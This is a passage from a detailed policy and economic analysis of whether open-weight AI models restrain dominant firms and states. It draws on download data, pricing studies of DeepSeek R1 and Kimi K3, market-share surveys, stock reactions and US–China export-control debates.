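| Difficulty fine-tuning or customizing | 18% |
| Inadequate model performance | 17% |

Cost was the most common complaint, but people who had given up on open models mentioned it about as often as those who still used them. Those who had given up more often mentioned trouble operating the models. Inadequate performance was among the least common complaints, which fits the evidence that open models are good enough for many commercial tasks.

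SlashData also compared companies of different sizes. Among closed-model users, 73% of those at large enterprises reached production, against 54% at small businesses. Among open-model users, the gap was only 57% to 53%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the barrier, large enterprises would do better with open models too, so open models must need better tools and hosting.

That inference is slightly too strong. A large enterprise has more money, but it may also have older systems, stricter rules and more users to serve. It can also more easily afford a closed service that handles all this, so the figures may partly reflect buying preferences. But if SlashData is right, that is fairly good news for advocates of open weights, because other companies can supply better tools without owning anything like Colossus 2.

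### What the weights leave out

None of this is enough to train the next model. A person who inspects a model's weights can't work out most of the decisions that produced them, such as which documents the developer included, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

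Released weights also don't include the training methods, unless the developer describes them. Even a full description usually leaves out the changes that didn't help. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 changes to its methods and finds that ten help. A competitor who reads only about those ten may spend months of computing time testing the other 190.

Some of what a laboratory knows is hard to write down. If a training run on thousands of chips starts going badly in its fifth week, the engineers have to decide whether the cause is the data, a setting or faulty hardware. Engineers who have seen such failures before will waste less time on wrong guesses. Meta's response to Llama 4 suggests how much this experience is worth. The company had plenty of chips, its own training data and the complete recipe for earlier Llama models, but Llama 4 still disappointed, and Meta responded by offering recruits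 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Advocates of open models agree that frontier training takes resources on this scale. The ATOM Project, a campaign for stronger American open models, estimated in 2025 that the United States needed several clusters of at least 10,000 H100-class chips to lead in open models. It warned that splitting the investment among many small projects would leave each with too little computing power. At Horinger's cost per unit, one such cluster would cost about $790 million, not counting staff pay.

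Weights do carry some of the knowledge, though, and outsiders can use them for research that may improve the next generation of models. The ATOM Project notes that American researchers used Alibaba's Qwen models for much of their work on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, a popular training method.

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. If he is right, knowledge gives a company an advantage that it must keep renewing, while chips give it a more durable one, because competitors can hire an engineer or read a paper much faster than they can build a power station to run more chips.

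### Whether openness entrenches large firms

Widder, Whittaker and West made a stronger objection in 2024, arguing that openness can entrench large companies as well as fail to weaken them. As Lee and colleagues summarize their case, even the most open model doesn't let people participate meaningfully if a few firms control the computing power for training and running it. Many firms that can train large models also rent out the machines others use to run them, so someone who downloads a model to avoid depending on Microsoft may still end up running it on Microsoft's cloud. Outsiders who improve the model or build tools for it may also make a large company's products more useful, without gaining any say over what that company does.

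*Economies of Open Intelligence* offers one way to test this, using Hugging Face's complete record of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues analyzed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, counting each user at most once a day per model. For most comparisons they excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching some old models that nobody is really using.

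Openness did not prevent concentration at first. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads of open models. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people began adapting it to different artistic styles. The share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%.

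Concentration started to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads. It remained low by one common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares and equals 1 for a monopoly. The published shares for the year to August 2025 give an index of about 0.05, roughly what 20 developers with equal shares would have. These shares understate the original developers' importance, because downloads of a repackaged model count toward whoever repackaged it. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22% of downloads.

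These results count against the idea that open models just reproduce the old companies' dominance. They don't refute Widder, Whittaker and West, who were concerned with who controls the computing power, because a download counts the same whether a student runs the model once on a laptop or a cloud company sells it to a million customers. The timing gives their argument some support. Participation widened when people could run and adapt the most exciting model on a gaming computer, and concentration rose again as models outgrew such machines. The average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters in 2025, up from 1.8 billion a year earlier. Concentration could also have risen because reasoning models became popular and a few Chinese companies happened to develop them.

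The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters, up from 326 million in 2023. Longpre and colleagues think this shows that typical developers lack the hardware for larger models. Lack of hardware is probably part of the reason, but many of these downloads were for tasks such as sorting text or recognizing images, which don't need a large model.

Lee and colleagues studied the software that people use to run models on their own machines. They collected 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp from March 2023 to March 2026, classified them mainly by which files they altered, and identified the contributors' employers where possible. They also read company statements and project discussions for evidence of motives. Widder is one of the three authors, so the study extends the 2024 argument to personal computers more than it independently tests it.

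The evidence supports both sides. Llama.cpp now runs on 17 kinds of hardware and supports 104 families of models. Its users also depend less on Nvidia than data centers do. Among versions labeled for particular hardware, Nvidia's accounted for 24% of downloads, while Apple's, Huawei's, AMD's and Intel's together accounted for 25%.

But individuals' share of accepted changes fell from about 65% in the early days to about 30% in 2026, as companies and the core team contributed more. Nvidia's engineers made about half of the recent changes to Vulkan support, which is supposed to work equally well on any company's graphics chips. At least one of those changes added a feature that only Nvidia's chips can use. For the typical model family, the company that released the models contributed nothing to making them run, leaving the work to the core team and volunteers.

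In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team, who maintain a leading program for running open models, became employees of Hugging Face. The company also hosts most open models and supplies the tools that convert them from one format to the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that running models locally raises the minimum level of participation but not necessarily the maximum.

The study's term for what companies are doing to this software, "capture", seems too strong in some cases. The license lets anyone copy llama.cpp and develop it separately, so Hugging Face would risk losing its users if it favored its own services too heavily. Its investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, which compete with one another, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant backer. But a separate version would need experienced maintainers, most of whom now work for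 Hugging Face. The study is more persuasive about how skilled labor accumulates in a few places than about anyone having abused that position.

### How much computing power a check needs

Advocates can reply that people don't need equal computing power to restrain a powerful organization. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a newspaper has to divide them among all its work, while the newspaper can use all of its own to investigate one contract. Checking a result can also be much easier than producing it. A thousand copies of a model might take a week to find a security flaw that an outside researcher could confirm in an hour. But the weaker side does worse when it has to guard everything it owns and the stronger side can choose where to attack.

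Renting makes the shortage of chips less serious for occasional users. Someone who wants to use K3 for an afternoon doesn't need to buy 18 H100s, and seven platforms sold access to Muse Spark Open on its first day. Even leading laboratories rent, and Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceX. Renting can support price competition between hosts, but it only changes who uses the existing chips. If everyone needs them at once, the richest customers can outbid the others. A cloud company is also unlikely to be a reliable supplier to people trying to limit its power.

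Many uses don't require a large model. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. It describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and use a model on their phones to diagnose it without a signal. A Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand has built its own speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. These people have gained independence from the large companies, but they still can't restrain them.

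Pooling resources might let more organizations train models, as the Swiss consortium did with public supercomputers and the AI Alliance hopes to do with Project Tapestry. So far the results have been small by frontier standards. In November 2025 the ATOM Project considered Ai2's Olmo 3 the best fully open language model. It has 32 billion parameters, and K3 has almost 90 times as many. More parameters don't always make a better model, but the comparison gives an idea of how much more computing power such projects would need.

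Zuckerberg doesn't expect equal access to models to produce equal power either. When he discusses criminals and terrorists in his essay, he says that law enforcement and the military will have enough compute to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and in some cases will have better models too. This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about criminals downloading weights. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that giving everyone superintelligence will let people check governments, because a police force with far more computing power than a gang may also have far more than a newspaper.

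If companies followed his plan to devote most of their capacity to individuals' goals, ordinary people could direct far more computing power than they could ever own. But the companies would still own the chips, and publishing model weights would not oblige them to keep sharing that capacity.

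## Effects on prices and market power

When a rival releases the weights of a good model, a dominant company keeps its chips but may have to charge less for access to its own model. Economists can check this part of the anti-monopoly argument more directly than the rest because prices and usage are recorded. Data from 2025 and 2026 show that open weights have made many capable models very cheap. There is much less evidence that the leading closed developers have lost market power as a result.

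### How public weights lower prices

Suppose a cloud company rents a server for $20 an hour and uses it to run an open model. The server produces 10 million tokens an hour, so each million costs the company $2. If it charges $5, a competitor can rent the same kind of server, download the same weights and charge $4. Competitors can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2. Nobody can do the same with a closed model, because its developer decides who may host it. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, all at the same price.

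Cheap open models also limit what a closed developer can charge. Measuring everything per million tokens, a well-informed customer will stay with the closed model only if

closed price ≤ open price + extra value of the closed service + cost of switching.

If the closed service is worth $3 more to the customer than the open model and switching would cost $2, the closed developer can charge up to $10 when the open model costs $5. Once competition among hosts lowers the open model's price to $1, the limit falls to $6. The customer saves $4, but the closed developer can still charge six times as much as the hosts.

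In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software can send requests to hundreds of models. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the new hosts offered open models. At least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models. Weighted by use, the price of an open model at a given host changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

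Public weights don't guarantee competition, though. Another 137 open models had only one host. Even when several companies hosted the same model, their prices often differed widely. Faster hosts tended to charge more, which explains some of the variation, but prices for a true commodity would be closer together.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek R1 is the clearest example of a large price gap. When DeepSeek released it in January 2025, it was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, an early version of o1, which was about 27 times as much. A company that generated 100 million output tokens a month would have paid $6,000 for o1-preview and $219 for R1. The savings of almost $5,800 a month could soon cover the few days of programming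 needed to switch.

DeepSeek couldn't easily have raised R1's price later, because anyone who could rent enough chips was free to host the model too. Taboga writes that the cost of renting chips limited what any seller could charge.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also close to the best closed models when it launched in July 2026, but it wasn't nearly as cheap. Taboga lists what several developers charged per million tokens at the time, along with the total cost of running each model through the Artificial Analysis tests:

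| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used so many that testing it cost only 29% less. Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker closed model from xAI, cost about a quarter as much to test as K3. Competition between closed developers can therefore lower prices too, and a fall in prices after an open release isn't necessarily due to the open weights.

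K3's launch was also a poor test of competition between hosts, because Moonshot set the price alone until it published the weights. In September, Mozilla put K3's list price at 30% of Fable 5's, the same ratio as at launch. Other companies can now undercut Moonshot, but they have to pay for the many chips needed to run a model about four times the size of R1.

### Whether closed developers respond

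Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were sold, and that new versions often cost about the same as the old ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, was a better model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but launched at nearly the same price per token.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports, by contrast, that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. The two findings could both be true if closed developers make few cuts but time them to follow open releases, or if they introduce cheaper models and leave the old prices alone. But a price cut soon after an open release is weak evidence that the release caused it, because better chips and software lower the cost of running every model.

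Open weights probably contributed to the long-run fall in prices, but it is also unclear by how much. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, while Demirer and colleagues estimate a fall of about 1,000-fold in two years. These estimates depend on which prices and tests the researchers use, and neither isolates the effect of open weights.

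Large price differences between open and closed models have also persisted. Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, controlling for age, developer and other features. They estimated that open models were about 87% cheaper than comparable closed ones, based on a regression coefficient of −2 for the natural logarithm of price.

To study why customers pay so much more for closed models, Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for cases on OpenRouter in which an open model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. If those customers knew about Qwen, they must have thought GPT-4.1's other advantages and avoiding the trouble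 of switching were together worth at least $1.82 per million input tokens.

Nagle and Yue then calculated what customers would save by always switching in such cases. Their preferred estimate for the whole market is $24.8 billion for 2025, or about 70% of spending. They estimate that open models had already saved customers only $0.35 to $1.23 billion.

Not all of the $24.8 billion is waste, because the calculation leaves out the cost of switching and benchmarks miss things that customers may reasonably pay for, such as reliability. The estimate also assumes that the whole market resembles OpenRouter, which handles less than 1% of it, and that prices wouldn't change if everyone switched. Some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model rather than an open one. The estimate is best read as a rough measure of how much more closed developers can charge because of things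 that benchmarks don't capture, including customers' ignorance of the alternatives.

### Why market shares disagree

People on both sides of the debate can cite striking market shares, because sources count different things. A token count treats every fragment of text alike, whether it costs a cent per million or $50. A revenue count gives more weight to expensive models. If open models supply a share *s* of tokens and cost *r* times as much per token as closed ones, their share of revenue is

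*sr*/(*sr* + 1 − *s*).

Nagle and Yue found that between May and September 2025, open models supplied 20.7% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of 15.7% of the price of closed models. This implies that open models earned about 4% of revenue, close to the 4.2% Nagle and Yue estimated directly.

The investor Tunguz later counted tokens from the OpenRouter models that could be classified as open or closed. Taboga measured the share of tokens that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) reports both tokens and spending for a similar service, which software companies use to reach many models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending and counts any business that pays a platform offering open and Chinese models, however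 little it spends.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | 20.7% open |
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | OpenRouter revenue | 4.2% open |
| Tunguz | June 2026 | Classified OpenRouter tokens | 69.1% open |
| Taboga | July 2026 | OpenRouter tokens | 23% from four American developers' closed models |
| Vercel | June 2026 | Tokens | 29% open |
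| Vercel | June 2026 | Spending | Just under 4% open |
| Fortune | July 2026 | Businesses that pay for AI | 6.1% pay such a platform |

Open models gained share on OpenRouter in 2026. Mozilla reports that in August, eight of the platform's ten most-used models by tokens were open, and that DeepSeek had overtaken Google in weekly requests. But if tokens from open models still cost 15.7% as much as those from closed models, a 69.1% share of tokens would bring in only about 26% of revenue.

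Many of OpenRouter's customers are also young companies that chose the service because it makes switching easy, so its figures probably overstate the use of open models among businesses that buy access to AI. But none of these counts includes people who run open models on their own machines. Studies of the same marketplace also differ. Demirer and colleagues' detailed figures show open models reaching 45% of tokens in August 2025, while Nagle and Yue never found more than about 30%.

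The claim that three providers account for 88% of American enterprises' API use comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. Menlo published the figure in December 2025 in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), and a World Economic Forum article repeated it in September 2026, crediting Menlo. The figure is the sum of Anthropic's 40%, OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%.

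Menlo surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American enterprises and asked what share of their AI work used each model. It weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and checked the results against published financial information. Menlo and the World Economic Forum both describe the 88% as a share of usage, but Menlo explains that its shares approximate dollars spent. The figure was nine months old when the World Economic Forum article used it, and it predates Kimi K3.

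Another investment firm's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. Both surveys show a few closed developers receiving most of the money, but neither is precise enough to establish each developer's share.

A high share of spending can also hide a loss of business. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month from a closed developer at $10 per million, then moves half of its work to an open model that costs $1 per million. The closed developer's monthly revenue falls from $1,000 to $500. But the customer now spends only $550 in total, so the closed developer still has 91% of the spending.

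Menlo's earlier figures suggest that the leading companies can compete hard without open weights. OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) put the three companies' combined share at 77%, eleven points lower than in December, and Meta's Llama at 9%. The surveys used different samples, so some of the change may not be real. Still, they show no sign that R1 had reduced the three companies' share of enterprise spending by the end of 2025.

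### How stock markets reacted

Investors care about future profits, so stock prices may show which companies they expect an open model to hurt. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared stock price changes around the releases of R1 and K3. For R1, he measured the change in closing prices from January 24 to 27, 2025, because investors took several days to react. For K3, he measured the change from July 15 to 17, 2026.

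| Type | Company or index | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American market | S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| | Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Chips | World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| | Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Large American technology companies | Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| | Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| | Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| | Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| American AI laboratories | Anthropic | n/a | −1.8% |
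| | OpenAI | n/a | −5.0% |
| Diversified Chinese companies | Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| | Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| | Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| Specialized Chinese laboratories | MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| | Z.ai (Zhipu) | n/a | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. After R1, it was companies that supplied computing power. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million to train the underlying model and another $294,000 on later training in reasoning. Outside estimates for training GPT-4 were around $79 million. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts disputed it. But if frontier models had become so cheap to make, the world might need fewer chips than investors had assumed.

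K3 came with no such claim about costs. Taboga thinks investors saw it as one more good supplier at existing prices. The companies that lost most had been selling similar models and had little other business to protect them. Z.ai had made the best open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but they have large businesses in cloud computing, games, phones and other areas.

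Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. These events could have made a release's effect look larger or smaller than it was. The prices for Anthropic and OpenAI come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, because neither company was publicly traded. General market news can't easily explain the 35% fall in Z.ai's share price, since technology shares worldwide fell by only 4.4%, but news about Z.ai itself might.

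If Taboga's interpretation is right, the K3 release counts against the anti-monopoly argument, because it seems to have hurt smaller challengers more than the companies advocates want to restrain. Z.ai and MiniMax also release weights, so losses on that scale could leave fewer companies able to keep publishing good models.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for a wider effect in the bond market around 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He tracked the yield on American government bonds, the annual return investors demand for lending to the government, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones.

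Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but the study can't show why. Open models might lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push yields up, or investors might expect faster growth or greater danger. The difference could also be a coincidence, if developers happened to release open and closed models when other news was moving yields in opposite directions. Björkegren's results for technology shares were too imprecise to show whether open releases reduce those companies' expected profits.

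### What protects closed developers

Taboga concludes more broadly that open weights move profits from one part of the AI industry to another without eliminating them. A company that sells only access to a model may lose a great deal when someone releases a similar one for free, but a company that also owns complementary assets can keep charging for those. Taboga describes five protections, each of which makes the closed service either more valuable or more expensive to leave.

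Bundling is probably the most important limit on how far open weights can lower prices. Someone who pays for a coding agent gets a model along with the software that controls it, tools for searching and running code, access to current information, enough chips to respond quickly, and promises about security and support. A free model replaces only the model in that package. Other companies can build the rest, but until they do, the closed developer can charge for the whole package.

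Switching costs protect a developer even if its package is no better than the alternatives. A business may have given an agent permission to use its internal systems and written hundreds of instructions to suit one model, and it would have to redo much of this work if it switched, as in Xu and colleagues' model of lock-in. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) found that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year. Large savings can still persuade a business to switch. Lindy, a startup that had used Anthropic's models, reportedly moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

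Developers can also make their products hard to compare, which Taboga calls differentiation. They sell families of models with different prices, speeds and abilities, so a rival that matches the best model doesn't replace the rest. Some models accept images or produce speech, and some write in a style that particular customers prefer. Demirer and colleagues found signs of such preferences on OpenRouter, where new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet.

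Trust matters most to customers such as banks, hospitals and governments. They may need a supplier that will sign a contract, keep data in a particular country and pay if something goes wrong, and downloading a model does not give them one. Chinese developers are also harder to trust because Chinese law can require them to cooperate with state intelligence. But a cloud company outside China can host a Chinese model, sign the contract itself and keep customers' data away from the developer, although customers would still have to worry about flaws or biases in the model. The need for trust therefore protects established cloud companies at least as much as it does the developers of closed models.

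The last protection is private data. Google has its index of the web, Meta has its social networks, and every provider learns from its customers' questions and corrections. Distillation weakens this advantage because a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers without seeing the data behind them.

Taboga gives two reasons why distillation may not be enough. Developers can hide the intermediate reasoning that would be most useful to copy. An imitator may also fail to learn how the original model recovers from mistakes, which matters more on long tasks. If the imitator has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step, it will go off course at least once in about 5% of 50-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Going off course doesn't always mean failure, and imitators can get further training of their own, so Taboga leaves open how long the original developer's advantage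 will last.

He expects AI to develop much as commercial software did after the 1990s, when free programs became popular without putting most sellers of paid ones out of business. Free web servers helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. Established companies also found ways to profit from the free programs. For instance, Oracle, the leading database seller, acquired the company behind MySQL, a popular free alternative.

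AI has followed this pattern so far. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the four American developers' share of OpenRouter tokens fell from 64% to 23%, but the number of tokens their closed models processed each week grew almost fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, despite investors' fears after R1.

Lower prices may explain little of this growth. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts the price of a model by 10%, customers use slightly over 10% more of it there, so they spend about the same in total. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, compared different models and found that those costing 10% less were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. Better models and the spread of agents probably did more to increase spending. If so, closed developers have prospered partly because the market was growing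 quickly, and open models could hurt them more if growth slowed.

The newsletter Interconnects predicts a similar division of the market, with a few closed laboratories remaining dominant while revenue from open models goes to many companies. Advocates of open weights could count that as a partial success, because many businesses would earn money without needing the leading laboratories' permission. But those laboratories would still face little competition for the most valuable work.

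### Lower prices and weaker market power

Prices can fall without companies losing market power. Suppose a closed developer charges $10 per million tokens when serving them costs $4, and two years later charges $2.50 when serving them costs $1. Its customers pay 75% less, but the developer still keeps 60% of each sale. A fall in that percentage, known as the margin, would be better evidence of lost market power. Margins are imperfect evidence too, because AI companies also have to recover the cost of research and training.

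Researchers would then have to show that open weights caused the fall. They could compare customers who have a good open alternative with customers who don't. For example, K3 is much closer to the best closed models in coding than in expert knowledge work. If software companies won larger discounts from closed developers after K3's release and consulting firms didn't, open weights would be a likely reason. This difference wouldn't appear in list prices, because developers usually charge the same list price for every use and negotiate discounts privately. Researchers would also have to account for competition from cheap closed models such as Grok 4.5.

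Customers' reactions to price increases would also help show whether open weights limit market power. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase for an open model. If other hosts kept their prices low and customers moved to them, publishing the weights limited DeepSeek's market power. Similarly, open models limit a closed developer's market power if customers switch to them after a price increase, or if the threat of switching prevents one.

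Market power also affects the terms of a sale. For instance, OpenAI can retire a model on six months' notice, and a provider may forbid customers from using its models' outputs to train a competing model. If closed developers offered longer notice or dropped their restrictions on training where customers had good open alternatives, that would be evidence of weaker market power even if prices stayed the same.

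With 90 companies hosting models on OpenRouter, a host that charges too much can easily lose customers. But most of these hosts need chips from Nvidia, which faces far less competition. If cheaper models let Nvidia charge more for its chips, it could gain much of the profit that closed developers lost, and customers would save less than the fall in those developers' margins.

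## Whether open weights keep any one state from dominating

Zuckerberg and other advocates expect open weights to restrain governments as well as companies. That could mean stopping one country from dominating others, or a government from dominating its own people. A downloaded model can free a ministry from a foreign supplier, but the ministry can also use it to watch the country's citizens.

### Cut off from abroad

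On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, including for American customers. Fable 5 was on sale again by mid-July, but foreign governments had seen how quickly a decision in Washington could stop a service they might depend on.

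The US government can't switch off copies of an open-weight model already running abroad, but how well those copies protect a country depends on whether it has the model installed and staff who know how to run it. Suppose a closed model does work worth $100,000 a day for a ministry, an open model could do work worth $80,000 a day, and a foreign government cuts off the closed one for 90 days. With no alternative, the ministry loses $9 million. If the open model is ready to use, the ministry loses only $20,000 a day, or $1.8 million in total. If it needs 60 days to set up the open model, it loses $6.6 million.

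The country would still depend on others for later versions. If it got no new models for a year, while the length of task that the best models could handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, its disadvantage would grow by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

A country running open weights would also need chips, and Nvidia, the main supplier, sells them under American export law. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), an interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on November 16 restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. Chips that a country already owns would keep working during a dispute. A country that rents them from a foreign cloud company is more exposed, because that company's government can order it to close the account. Huawei sells an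 alternative, but buying from it means depending on China.

### The case for technological sovereignty

Many governments say they want technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to run and change the technology they rely on without another state's permission. LeCun expects most of them to adapt open models to their own languages and laws, and an essay in Just Security makes the same prediction.

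AI Singapore, a national program, has for several years built models for Southeast Asian languages on open weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba. It doesn't control any of those companies, but if one stops publishing weights or changes its terms, the program can build on another company's model. The Swiss consortium that trained its own model is more independent, but its model is much less capable.

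Civil-society groups often want sovereignty for communities as well as states, and some are wary of openness. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own speech models, has kept control of its language data because it thinks open release mostly benefits people who already have the resources to exploit it. It also thinks a community can lose control of its language by publishing too much.

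A government that no longer depends on a foreign supplier also escapes any limits the supplier imposed. That is welcome if the supplier's home government bullies other countries, but less so if the supplier was refusing to help with censorship.

### Why so many strong open models are Chinese

Commercial motives explain part of China's position. Its laboratories had less to lose than the American leaders by giving models away.

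A shortage of chips gave Chinese laboratories another reason to publish weights. A company that can't serve all the demand for its model loses less by letting others host it, and hosts abroad can buy chips that the developer can't. American export controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese laboratories to publish weights, while also making it harder for them to train good models.

The Chinese government has also promoted open release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting on a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China, notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". According to the report, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading developers absorb heavy losses. This support helps explain how they can afford to release so much, but it doesn't prove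 that officials order each release.

In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, and that American models such as Mythos had made the officials more concerned about protecting Chinese technology. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the following week and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so any new limits didn't stop those releases. But countries that build on Chinese weights depend on Beijing continuing to let companies publish them.

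People disagree about whether American controls work. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that chip controls have slowed foreign laboratories and should continue. Stout thinks export controls are failing and have serious unintended consequences. Kimi K3 doesn't settle the matter, because a White House official said Moonshot built it using banned Nvidia chips as well as distillation. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, K3 shows that the controls failed to keep banned chips from Moonshot, and it is little evidence of what Chinese laboratories could achieve under effective controls.

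The November rule is meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, which they could do by renting time in a data center abroad (House Select Committee on China, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). American developers are also making distillation harder. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it has cut the amount of reasoning text that others can extract by 90 to 99%. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two efforts together as a serious threat to Chinese developers.

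If these measures succeed, the world could lose its main suppliers of strong open models. Existing weights would remain available, but the best American replacement so far, Muse Spark Open, trails the best Chinese models. Reflection released its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in early October. Unless the developers of such models catch up quickly, a policy designed to keep China from dominating AI would also leave the leading closed American developers with less competition.

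### The American debate over a ban

Federal officials were weighing restrictions well before Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

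K3 revived the idea in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, which might discourage American companies from using Chinese models even if there were no outright ban. It also says that listing a laboratory would effectively block American access to its technology. That seems doubtful for published weights, since Z.ai is already on the list and people can still download its models.

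Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, observes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce, and that critics expected a ban to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. These objections are in tension, because a ban that changed nothing couldn't encourage monopolies, but both could be partly right. Although the government would struggle to find a student with a copy on a laptop, it could easily order Amazon or Microsoft to stop hosting a model. Since price competition depends mostly on hosts, a ban that individuals could evade could still damage competition considerably.

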